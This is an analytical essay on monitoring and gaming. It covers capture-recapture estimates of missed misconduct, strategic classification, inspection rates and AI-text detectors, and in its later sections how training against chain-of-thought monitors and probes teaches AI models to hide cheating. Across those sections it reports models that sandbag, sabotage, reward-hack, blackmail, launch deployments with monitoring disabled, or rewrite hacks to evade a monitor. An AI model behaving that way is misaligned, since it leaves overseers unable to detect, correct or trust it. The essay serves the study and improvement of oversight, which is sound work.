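That holds only if Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other firms. The evidence for this is fairly good. In the three years before the collapse, 16.4% of Andersen's clients and 13.7% of other firms had accounts that needed restating, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if the difference was real, it would produce a ratio of 0.84, well above 0.34. When the researchers repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the extra attention had faded, the ratio for restatements was 1.12. The ratio for shareholder lawsuits was 0.63, which is less reassuring, though there were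 too few lawsuits to distinguish it from 1.

I would worry more about what counts as fraud.

The cases are allegations that companies settled or accounts that they corrected, and none established intent. A nervous new auditor might also insist on a restatement that Andersen's rivals would not have demanded from their own clients. If some of the extra cases reflect such caution, the normal detection rate would be higher than 33%.

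### Two detectors on the same cases

An organisation with two detectors can estimate how much misconduct both missed from how much the cases they flagged overlap. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish are in the next.

Suppose two detectors search the same transcripts, and reviewers confirm 60 cases from the first and 50 from the second, with 30 in common. The first detector caught 30 of the second one's 50 cases, which suggests that its recall is 60%. If its 60 cases are 60% of the total, the total is 100:

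estimated total = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the detectors found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different cases, so both missed about 20.

The calculation assumes that the cases the first detector catches are no easier than average for the second. They usually are easier, because blatant misconduct is easy for both to catch. For example, two detectors that each catch 90% of 50 blatant cases and 10% of 50 subtle ones would each find 50 cases, with about 41 in common. Together they would find 59 of the 100 cases. The estimated total would be 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61, so the organisation would believe it had missed two cases when it had missed 41.

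Misconduct that neither detector can see doesn't affect the estimate at all. OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with employees' reports has the same weakness.

The estimate is more trustworthy when the detectors use different evidence. The list of people who disclosed offshore accounts was a good test of the tax auditors because it came from a crackdown on foreign banks, not from tax returns. For AI agents, a probe and a transcript monitor probably share fewer blind spots than two transcript monitors. But if two detectors specialise in different kinds of misconduct, they will flag too few of the same cases and the estimate will be too high. If the detectors in the first example had only 10 cases in common, the estimated total would be 300.

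### Synthetic test cases

AI developers mostly rely on another method, testing their monitors on made-up transcripts of misconduct. They know the right answer for each one and can make as many as they like, so they can test whether a monitor catches sabotage even if no agent has ever attempted it.

GovAI argues that what Anthropic and OpenAI have published doesn't allow outsiders to judge how well their monitoring works overall. It recommends that companies:

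- report what fraction of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
- report what fraction of synthetic test cases reach a human reviewer
- report what fraction of those the reviewers escalate
- report how long detection takes
- make the test cases resemble the attacks they are worried about.

Multiplied together, the first three figures give a rough recall for the whole chain, including the outputs that no monitor reads.

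Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to measure detection from end to end, especially how much human reviewers catch. They note that agents at OpenAI have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. A company that feeds test cases straight into the monitor won't notice a gap like that.

GovAI's last recommendation is the hardest to follow, because nobody has a collection of real AI sabotage to base test cases on. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) examines how a monitor's measured miss rate varies with the choice of test cases. A monitor with 95% recall on synthetic cases could therefore have far lower recall on an agent that behaves in a way the developer didn't imagine.

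Outside assessors could at least check that a company's tests are sensible. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that they work inside the developers, and reports that METR's pilot addressed most of the questions about which agents a monitor covers and how accurate it is. The pilot didn't examine whether flags reach the right people in time. Such work can also take longer than planned, as when METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face incident grew from two days on site to six.

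### Audits of models with known faults

Researchers can also plant the fault in a whole model and ask auditors to find it. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, on some tests. A blue team had to work out which ones. To win, it had to estimate the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each model that sandbagged and at 50% or less for each harmless one.

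The blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase. In the second phase it had another 80 and could also train the models.

| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

In phase one, the team judged only Oak correctly. It accused Oak and all three harmless models, and wrongly concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. One of its four accusations was correct, whereas accusing all five models would have got two right. In phase two, it caught Cedar and cleared Maple but reversed its correct verdict on Oak, so it finished with two right out of five.

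The red team had made deliberate underperformance look like inability and given some models harmless quirks that looked suspicious. Relying on deception probes would have given the blue team somewhat better answers in phase one, but the probes also raised false alarms, and the team didn't trust them enough.

Training was more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Training on a single correct example from the test restored the sandbagging models' full performance. Some harmless models improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

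The game may have been harder than real audits in one respect. The red team trained the models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing, whereas a model that decided by itself to sandbag might leave evidence in its chain of thought. The blue team also ran out of time for some tests that later looked promising, but Taylor and colleagues warn that success after the answers are known is weak evidence that the team could have won.

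Anthropic's auditors did much better against models that weren't trained to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless ones. An automated auditor tested the models in about 2,100 simulated conversations and tasks. Samuel Bowman, who reviews the results of Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review these. He identified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur more than a 97% chance of being one.

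The automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs on its own. It nearly always recognised sabotage in individual transcripts, but the evidence disappeared when it averaged the scores and wrote its summary. If 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 3, the overall average is 3.07, which looks no different from a harmless model's. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

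The harmless models made the task harder than usual because they misbehaved more than the models Anthropic releases. Compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have stood out on their average scores, and the automated auditor would have succeeded on its own.

Catching three out of three saboteurs is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. These saboteurs also took actions that were plainly harmful to anyone who read the right transcript. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model whose sabotage always looks like an honest mistake to be much harder to catch. Auditors might then have to compare its average performance across many tasks, which the researchers had not seen their automated auditor do effectively.

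## How people and companies adapt to being watched

A flagging system can get worse without any change to its software, because people learn what it flags. Suppose a company starts flagging taxi claims above €50 that come without a receipt. One employee who used to invent taxi rides stops. Another keeps inventing them but keeps each claim below €50. A third, who has never cheated but often loses receipts, now pays for long rides to clients out of their own pocket.

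All three responses reduce the number of flags, so the company can't tell from the flags whether its staff have become more honest. Total spending on taxis would be a better guide, because it would hardly change if most of the cheats had switched to smaller claims. It would fall if cheats stopped cheating, but also if honest people stopped claiming. To separate those two, the company would have to ask staff what they no longer claim for.

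### Gaming a known rule

Engineers who train a detector on past cases usually assume that future cases will look similar. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), which largely began research on detectors that people try to fool. They had seen simple spam filters work well until spammers learned to get past them, and noted that fraudsters also learn to avoid whatever gave them away before.

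"Adversarial Classification" (Dalvi et al., 2004) models spam filtering as a game in which the spammer can alter a message at a cost. The spammer looks for the cheapest changes that would get the message delivered, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth. For example, an advert altered so much that it no longer helps sell the product isn't worth delivering. The filter's designer can do the same calculation, predict which messages spammers will alter, and adjust the filter. In experiments, a filter built this way could do far better than an ordinary one.

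Innocent senders never change anything in that game. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) lets everyone adapt. For example, children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, but if a school used the number of books to choose its pupils, parents could buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

In their model, a Jury publishes a rule for accepting people. A Contestant, who knows the rule, can then pay to change what the Jury sees. The Jury wants to judge people by what they were like before they changed anything. A person who would otherwise fail makes the change when

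benefit of passing > cost per point × points needed

Suppose people with a real score of 10 or more are qualified, and a system flags anyone who scores below 10. If avoiding a flag is worth $1 and faking each extra point costs $0.25, anyone less than four points short gains by faking the rest, because faking four points would cost the full $1.

The Jury can respond by raising the pass mark to 14. Anyone with a real score below 10 would then have to fake more than four points, and passing isn't worth that much to them. But qualified people with real scores below 14 would also have to fake points to pass.

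| Real score | Pass mark 10 | Pass mark 12 | Pass mark 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (unqualified) | Pays 0.75 and passes | Gives up | Gives up |
| 9 (unqualified) | Pays 0.25 and passes | Pays 0.75 and passes | Gives up |
| 11 (qualified) | Passes free | Pays 0.25 and passes | Pays 0.75 and passes |
| 13 (qualified) | Passes free | Passes free | Pays 0.25 and passes |

If faking each point took only 0.1 units of effort, people could gain by faking almost ten points, and the Jury would have to raise the mark to 20. A Jury therefore does better to rely on features that are hard to change. Hardt and colleagues tested this idea on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. A spammer who posts a link to a malicious site can't remove the link without defeating the purpose of the post. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers did only a little gaming and the researchers' estimates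 of how hard each feature was to change were only roughly right.

The best pass mark is easy to find when there is a single score and each point takes the same effort to gain. When there are many features and the effort needed to change them follows a more complicated pattern, Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to the best rule can be NP-hard, which means there is almost certainly no efficient method that always works. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) contains a similar result for the easier goal of finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve.

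### What a stricter rule costs honest people

The Jury in this game cares only about accuracy, so it would choose a pass mark of 14. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) also considers the social burden of a rule, which is the average cost to a qualified person of passing. For the two qualified people in the table, the burden is 0 at a pass mark of 10, 0.125 at 12 and 0.5 at 14.

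Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable under fairly broad assumptions about costs. Any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the rule that would be best without gaming must have a higher pass mark, which increases the burden. They suggest that an institution should often choose a pass mark in between, such as 12 in the example. An aid agency, for instance, would waste money if it ignored gaming entirely, but the strictest rule would put the heaviest burden on the disaster victims least able to bear it.

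The burden is also unequal. Suppose some people have to pay 0.5 per point instead of 0.25. With a pass mark of 14, a qualified person with a score of 11 needs 3 more points. At the higher rate, they would have to pay 1.5 for something worth 1, so they would give up. An equally qualified person with the same score and the lower rate would pay 0.75 and pass.

Even when raising a score is equally hard for everyone, a group does worse if its qualified members start with lower scores. Milli and colleagues found in 301,536 US credit scores that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. A lender that raised its cutoff to guard against gaming would therefore add more to the burden on creditworthy Black borrowers than on creditworthy white borrowers. The scores and repayments are real, but the researchers assumed how hard it is to raise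 a score by one point, so the data are better evidence of which group would lose more than of how much.

### Real improvement

The effort people put into passing was wasted in every case so far, but it can also be useful. For example, a parent who hears that books matter might start reading to their child. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a scoring rule can encourage this kind of effort instead of gaming.

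Their main example is a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. The student can study, cheat on the test, or copy homework answers from the internet. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, while an hour of either kind of cheating adds 3 points to only one, so cheating is the quickest way to raise either score alone.

A teacher can make studying a better choice than cheating by giving the test and the homework equal weight. If each hour of studying raises both scores by 2 points, and each hour of cheating raises only one of them by 3, an hour of studying adds ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 2 points to the final grade and an hour of cheating adds ½ × 3 = 1.5. If the test counts for 80% of the grade, however, an hour of cheating on it adds 2.4 points, while an hour of studying still adds 2. Studying remains the best choice as long as the test counts for between one-third and two-thirds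 of the grade.

Sometimes no weighting of the test and homework will get the student to study. To match the scores from an hour of studying, the student could cheat on the test for 2/3 of an hour and copy homework for another 2/3. That takes 1⅓ hours, so studying is more efficient. But if cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the student would need only 2/5 + 2/5 = 0.8 hours, and could use the remaining time to raise the scores further. The teacher would then have to make cheating harder or grade something else.

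Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the same test works in general. A scoring rule can encourage a kind of effort only if people can't get equally good scores by putting less effort into something else. If some sensible rule can encourage that effort, a weighted sum can too. An evaluator should therefore look for several measures that good conduct improves together but that people have to game separately. For example, a restaurant can pay for flattering reviews or pay people to visit, but better food brings both good reviews and customers.

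The model requires the teacher to know roughly how well cheating works and the student to respond rationally to the weights. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends it to people who only partly understand the rule and want to reach a pass mark rather than get the highest possible score. An AI agent rewarded in training for passing tests faces a similar choice between solving the task and gaming the tests.

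### Company reports and cash deposits

Companies have adapted their writing to software that reads it. According to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), automated downloads of US companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. Investors use many of the programs that download these reports to help decide what to buy.

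In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues found that companies with more machine readers made their reports easier for software to process and used fewer words that the software would count as negative. They also examined what changed after two new tools for measuring tone became available, a list of negative financial words published in 2011 and the language model BERT in 2018. Both comparisons suggested that machine readers caused the change. Companies with better news might also use fewer negative words, but that wouldn't explain why they avoided the particular words that software had begun to count.

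As the cost-benefit rule predicts, the effect was stronger at companies with more to gain, such as those that needed outside finance, and at those with less risk of being sued. The effect isn't evidence that companies lied, because a report can state the same bad news in milder words. But now that companies know investors' software counts negative words, the count is less informative.

US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, and some customers keep their deposits just below that limit. The limit is public and changing the size of a deposit takes almost no effort, so reports are easy to avoid. Keeping deposits small deliberately to avoid a report is a crime, and banks look for it.

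When banks look for customers who keep their deposits small to avoid a report, they can also flag innocent ones. A bakery might deposit $9,000 at a time because its insurance covers only $10,000 of cash on the premises, and the bank would see much the same pattern. If the owner found out that these deposits looked suspicious, they might start making smaller deposits more often, which could look worse.

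### Honest people who change what they do

Other innocent people may give up something valuable to avoid suspicion. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite an argument by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks about software that estimates the risk of child abuse. If the software counts the use of public services, such as food stamps and public housing, families may avoid those services for fear of a high score. Their children could be worse off as a result, and the families' lower scores would be misleading.

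The clearest examples come from students who write their own essays but worry about AI-text detectors. In a Techdirt (2026) article, a parent describes how a school's software scored their child's essay as 18% AI-written. The child spent an afternoon removing words and testing sentences one at a time. Replacing "devoid" with "without" finally reduced the score to 0%.

NBC News' *To avoid accusations of AI cheating, college students are turning to AI* describes Brittany Carr, a student at Liberty University who feared that a second accusation would cost her her financial aid from the Department of Veterans Affairs. Carr ran all her work through an AI detector and rewrote every section it highlighted. She felt that her writing no longer gave insight into anything, and later decided to leave the university. Jacobs reports in *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans* that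 some students have started using AI tools only to avoid being flagged by detectors.

Huxiu's *大学生论文AI率检测* (2026), a report on final-year students, describes Chinese universities that require a thesis to score no more than 20% AI-written on a detector. One student, Xu Qin, scored 56%. The detector had marked passages she had written herself, and even quotations from half of her twelve interviewees. She spent more than 200 yuan lowering the score, about four or five days' living expenses for an ordinary student.

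Students told Huxiu that clear, well-organised prose was more likely to fail, so some added clumsy sentences on purpose. This didn't always work. One student edited a classmate's thesis by hand, and its score rose from 99% to 99.6%. Theses full of drawings, data or code tended to get low scores anyway, so the burden fell mostly on humanities students.

Honest writers may struggle to know what to change to avoid being flagged. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English speakers with professionally edited versions. The same edits raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. Dishonest writers may have an easier time. In tests for *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), two commercial detectors often flagged human writing that AI had only polished, but caught less than 4% of AI-written text after a tool had disguised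 it.

Nobody has a good estimate of how many honest students change their writing to avoid being falsely flagged by AI detectors. A YouGov poll of more than 2,300 UK students found that 75% of those who used AI felt at least some stress about false flags, according to FE News' *UK Student AI Use Hits 71% as 75% Face ‘AI Detector Anxiety’* (2026). But students who feel stress don't necessarily rewrite their essays, and some of them may have used AI in ways their universities forbid. Studiosity, which commissioned the poll, sells support services for students.

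Teachers can't easily tell how students have responded to being watched. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, a teacher who enforced a policy against AI misuse doesn't know whether it reduced misuse or taught students to hide it better. A record number of students dropped the teacher's courses in the first week, after hearing about the policy. That alone could reduce the number of flags, even if the students who stayed behaved no differently.

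### How often to inspect

People can't adjust to a detector's threshold if the organisation chooses cases at random. The organisation then has to decide how many cases to inspect. Suppose someone gains *g* by cheating if nobody inspects them and loses *F* if somebody does. If the chance of an inspection is *p*, the average gain from cheating is

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pF*

An honest person gains and loses nothing, so cheating and honesty are equally attractive when this equals zero:

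*p* = *g* / (*g* + *F*)

If *g* is €1,000 and *F* is €19,000, then *p* is 1,000 / 20,000, or 5%. Cheating brings an average gain of €200 if the chance of inspection is 4%, and an average loss of €200 if it is 6%. An organisation can therefore deter cheating by inspecting only 6% of cases, provided that people know the rate and respond to it rationally.

Inspectors also make mistakes. If an inspection catches only 80% of cheats, the required rate rises to 6.25%. If it also leads to the punishment of 20% of the honest people inspected, the rate rises to 8.2%, because honesty no longer guarantees safety. In general, with recall *r* and false positive rate *q*,

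*p* = *g* / (*r*(*g* + *F*) − *qF*)

If recall is very low, even inspecting everyone won't make cheating unprofitable. With the same gain and loss and no false positives, cheating would stay profitable if inspections caught fewer than 5% of the cheats they examined.

A bigger difficulty is that successful inspections look like a waste of money. If inspecting 6% of cases makes everyone honest, inspectors find nothing and their managers may cut the budget, after which cheating becomes worthwhile again. Suppose each inspection costs €100 and catching a cheat is worth €5,000 to the organisation. Inspecting pays for itself only if at least 2% of people cheat. If the organisation can't commit to an inspection rate, the only stable outcome is for 2% of people to cheat and for inspectors to check 5% of cases.

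Heavier penalties wouldn't reduce cheating in that situation. If the loss rose from €19,000 to €99,000, the organisation could inspect only 1% of cases, but 2% of people would still cheat, because the cheating rate depends only on the organisation's costs and benefits. The organisation would do better to announce a 6% inspection rate and keep to it even when inspectors find nothing.

### Secret detectors and published rules

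Many organisations keep their detectors secret so that people can't game them. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for accuracy, but don't consider it a robust solution. Details can leak, and outsiders can often work out the rule by watching whom it accepts. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. It can also hurt honest people who would follow the rule if they knew what it was.

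An organisation can also reveal part of the rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) analyses an institution that publishes a list of possible rules that includes the real one. For example, a tax office might announce that this year it will look closely at either travel expenses or home-office costs. Taxpayers would then have reason to be careful with both. But choosing the best list is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method works in every case.

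An organisation is often better off publishing what it forbids and keeping secret only whom it will inspect. Anti-doping authorities publish a list of banned substances, so athletes can avoid them, but carry out many tests without notice. When athletes are chosen at random, knowing this doesn't help them predict who will be tested. But random inspections fall mostly on innocent people and ignore good reasons for suspicion, so most organisations will want to use targeted ones as well.

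Publishing a detector's threshold is different from publishing a rule, because it gives people a number to aim for without necessarily telling them how to behave. A student accused of breaking a rule against AI-written essays can show drafts and notes in their defence. But if the limit is a detector score of 20%, a student who wrote their own thesis and scored above it may have to keep rewording it until the score falls, even though they haven't broken a rule against AI writing.

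## How AI agents change when a monitor or scorer affects their reward

An AI agent can adapt to a flagging system without working out what it flags, the way people do, because training changes the agent. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and software gives each attempt a reward. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make whatever it did in the high-reward attempts more likely. If flags lower the reward, the model will do more of whatever doesn't get flagged, including honest work and any misconduct the monitor misses. Training doesn't distinguish between the two because they earn the same reward.

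### Three ways to pass a test

Suppose a coding agent can handle a hard task in three ways. Honest work passes the tests 40% of the time, and open cheating always passes. Hidden cheating, which the monitor seldom notices, takes more skill and passes 90% of the time. A pass earns 1 point, or nothing if the monitor flags the attempt.

| | Passes | Flagged | Average reward without the monitor | Average reward with it |
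|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 40% | 1% | 0.40 | 0.396 |
| Open cheating | 100% | 90% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Hidden cheating | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Without the monitor, training favours open cheating. With the monitor, it favours hidden cheating, which earns twice as much as honest work.

If hidden cheating is rare at first, it takes time to become common. Suppose each round of training multiplies each method's share of attempts by e^(reward), then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

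| Rounds of training | Honest | Open cheating | Hidden cheating | Attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| 5 | 82% | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| 15 | 12% | 0.1% | 88% | 9% |

Cheating falls by almost half after five rounds with the penalty. After fifteen rounds, the agent cheats in 88% of its attempts, but the monitor still flags only 9% of them.

Honest work would earn more than hidden cheating under a better monitor, one that caught over 56% of hidden cheats. A heavier penalty could also work. If a flagged attempt lost 5 points, honest work would earn 0.35 on average and hidden cheating 0.31. But heavy penalties also make false positives more damaging. If the monitor flagged 2% of honest attempts instead of 1%, honest work would earn only 0.29, less than hidden cheating.

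Whether an agent learns to hide its cheating also depends on how it behaves at the start of training, because reward can only strengthen behavior the agent sometimes tries.

### Penalising the chain of thought

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the first clear demonstration of a model learning to hide its cheating from a monitor that affected its reward, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained the model on coding tasks where it could cheat, for example by making the tests pass without writing a program that worked. A monitor read the model's chain of thought, and the model received less reward when its reasoning revealed a hack. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intent, so its reasoning looked innocent to the monitor.

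The researchers kept the agent's commands and code from the monitor so they could study pressure on the reasoning alone. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay that reviews this research, cites Josh Levy's objection that this made hiding the cheating the easiest option, because the agent only had to change what it wrote in its reasoning. If the monitor had also read the code, working honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheating in both places. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

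OpenAI proposed keeping chains of thought informative by training only against monitors that can't see them. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* finds that this may not be enough. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning as well. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces the reasoning that came before it. The paper offers partial remedies for both effects. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found in 2026 that concealment learned this way can carry over to tasks that weren't in the training.

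### When penalties produce honesty

Penalties sometimes make models honest. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, simulates a developer whose human raters prefer a lie to the truth unless a lie detector catches it. The detector reads the model's activations, as a probe does.

When the model learned from replies it wrote during training and the detector's recall was below about 70%, it learned to evade the detector and lied more than 85% of the time. It lied less than 25% of the time under any of three conditions:

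- the detector's recall was above about 80%
- training strongly penalised the model for drifting from its original, honest behaviour
- the model learned from a fixed set of replies instead of its own new ones.

The toy example would predict the large difference between 70% and 80% recall, because honesty earns more reward than lying once the detector catches enough lies. But a developer still couldn't trust a model that lies in up to a quarter of its replies. The detector also reacted partly to features unrelated to honesty, and the researchers could write a sensible reply by hand that misled it.

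In *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), Taufeeque and colleagues trained models on coding tasks where the models naturally learned to cheat on the tests. They penalised the models using probes trained to detect deception in other settings. Some models came to evade the probes through changes in their activations, and others through changes in what they wrote. A heavy enough penalty, combined with strong pressure to stay close to the original model, produced honest models instead. That pressure also limits how much a model can learn from the training.

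Probes can stop working even if nobody trains against them. Jayabahu cites a result from the same study in which models were trained only on whether their code passed. After that training, the probes' AUROC in unfamiliar settings averaged 0.376 across four models, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The results varied widely between models, however, and Jayabahu's own experiments show that a probe with reversed scores doesn't prove that the activations have lost information about the truth.

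Using several monitors at once may make them harder to evade. Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to insert hidden flaws into code while avoiding detection. The model learned to get past a monitor that read only the code, and one that read both the code and the model's reasoning. When it had to get past both monitors at once, it could no longer use its reasoning to succeed more often without alerting the second one.

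Kaufmann and colleagues propose a way to predict which penalties will make models harder to monitor. They compare what the reward encourages in a model's output with what it encourages in its reasoning. The two conflict if, for example, the model is rewarded for cheating but penalized for writing about it. They found that training on conflicting rewards did make models harder to monitor. Rewarding a model for writing its reasoning in clear English probably wouldn't conflict with most tasks, so it should be safer.

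These conditions are hard to check in practice. A detector with 80% recall on previously collected lies may catch far fewer of the lies that a model learns to tell during training, and its recall on those new lies determines whether honesty earns the model more reward than lying.

### Accidental grading of reasoning

OpenAI tries not to reward or punish its models for what they write in their chains of thought, but in 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally done so while training models including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. Some of the AI models that graded training attempts could see the reasoning. These graders scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. OpenAI discovered the mistake when it built a system to detect such errors and ran it on past training.

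OpenAI looked for damage in several ways:

- It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't. They disagreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions were worded slightly differently.
- It tracked the monitorability score from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training.
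- It trained GPT-5.4 Instant again and found no effect on the score. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- It ran experiments that graded reasoning on purpose. All but one involved more affected attempts than any of the released models, and they didn't change the properties of reasoning that OpenAI examined.

OpenAI concluded that accidentally grading models' chains of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning (RL) was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research mostly agrees in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, estimating that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the concern the mistake would otherwise have added.

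The remaining concern is that penalizing rare statements could change the model's behavior without being detected. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the graders marked down only those. That would be 15 in every million training attempts, too few for OpenAI's comparison of graders to detect. But training is so large that this might still teach the model to stop mentioning such goals. If the training used ten trillion tokens, as Redwood suggests it might have, those attempts would have contained about 150 million tokens. The monitorability score might not change, because the model would reason as openly as before about everything else.

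Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that something like this happened. It also points out that OpenAI left some claims unsupported, so the evidence wouldn't persuade a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively.

Anthropic made a similar disclosure in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error gave the software that calculated rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes. The affected episodes were computer-use and office tasks, along with a few science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models' reasoning, but thinks it may have affected Mythos Preview's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down.

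Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier cases in which Anthropic trained against a model's chain of thought. With Claude Opus 4, this happened apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to prioritize avoiding it. A separate error affected less than 0.01% of Claude Opus 4.6's training, mostly near the end.

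Redwood argues that checking 100 random training examples would probably have caught the largest error. If 8% of examples are faulty, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or 99.98%. For an error that affects 0.01% of examples, the chance is about 1%. Redwood also suggests changing the reasoning, leaving everything else the same, and seeing whether the reward changes. A developer could run this test automatically on far more examples.

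In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly having kept its models' reasoning out of training, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had made this mistake too. A company that hasn't disclosed the mistake may not have looked for it yet.

### Fixing whatever gets flagged

A monitor can influence training even when its flags never affect a reward, for example when a developer trains two versions of a model and releases the one with fewer flags.

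| | Sessions with misconduct | Monitor's recall | Sessions correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 2% | 80% | 1.6% |
| Version B | 4% | 30% | 1.2% |

The developer would choose version B, which misbehaves twice as often. One such choice does little harm on average, but developers make many. They repeatedly change the training and check the flags, and each time they are more likely to keep a change that hides misconduct than one that leaves it visible.

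A test by Anthropic suggests how much repeated feedback can help a model evade a monitor. Its researchers took transcripts of reward hacks that their training monitor reliably caught and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to be harder to detect. When the model had one attempt at each transcript, the monitor still caught every hack often enough that Anthropic would have treated it as a severe problem. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's explanations, about 40% of the hacks fell below that detection rate. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train its models against this monitor.

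Anthropic acts on what its monitors find but tries to limit the training pressure this creates. When a monitor reveals a problem, researchers look for the cause and build a separate test that reproduces it. They then train on a third set of data, which resembles neither the test nor the original case, and keep the monitor for checking the final result. Correcting some models' tendency to blackmail people took several months. Anthropic has deliberately left some other problems alone because it hasn't studied their causes well enough to fix them this way.

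This should make a fix more likely to address the cause instead of just removing the flags. But developers still fix only the problems they find, so misconduct that the monitors never flag stays in the model.

### Should developers train on the monitor's signal?

Some researchers think that developers should keep monitors out of training entirely. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training against a monitor "the Most Forbidden Technique". They worry mainly that the developer loses a way to measure misconduct. After such training, both an honest model and one that has learned to evade the monitor get few flags, so a clean result means very little. A company may also be tempted to announce that it has solved the problem, and outsiders would find it hard to prove otherwise.

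Neel Nanda is more open to using a monitor's signal in training. He argues that all training rewards some imperfect proxy for good behaviour, that developers already penalise bad outputs, and that only experiments can show whether penalising reasoning or activations is worse. John Wentworth accepts the comparison but concludes that penalising bad outputs is also a mistake, because it rewards misconduct that looks good.

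There is also a practical reason to correct known misconduct. One commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* gives the example of sandbagging, which may happen often but do little harm each time. Developers gain little from watching the same failure repeatedly, and they need models that try hard at safety research.

The post includes a calculation of when training is worth the risk. Suppose that 60% of the models a developer might end up with are aligned, 30% scheme in ways the monitor can detect, and 10% scheme undetectably. (A scheming model hides that its goals differ from its developer's.) If training removes only the detectable schemers, the probability of an aligned model rises from 60% to 86% (60 / 70), and the probability of an undetectable schemer rises from 10% to 14% (10 / 70).

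Training has to convert detectable schemers into aligned models to avoid increasing the risk of an undetectable schemer. The ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers would have to rise from 6:1 to at least 9:1. If 60% of possible models were detectable schemers and only 30% were aligned, the ratio would have to rise from 3:1 to 9:1. So the more often a monitor finds scheming, the more cautious a developer should be about training against it. However, nobody knows how to estimate these numbers well.

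A developer can also use the monitor to reject models instead of training them. In an example by Matt MacDermott, only 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another method, half the models that pass will be aligned, since 9% of all models are aligned and pass, and another 9% are misaligned and pass. If the developer penalises failure during training instead, and models can easily learn to fool the test, only about 10% will be aligned.

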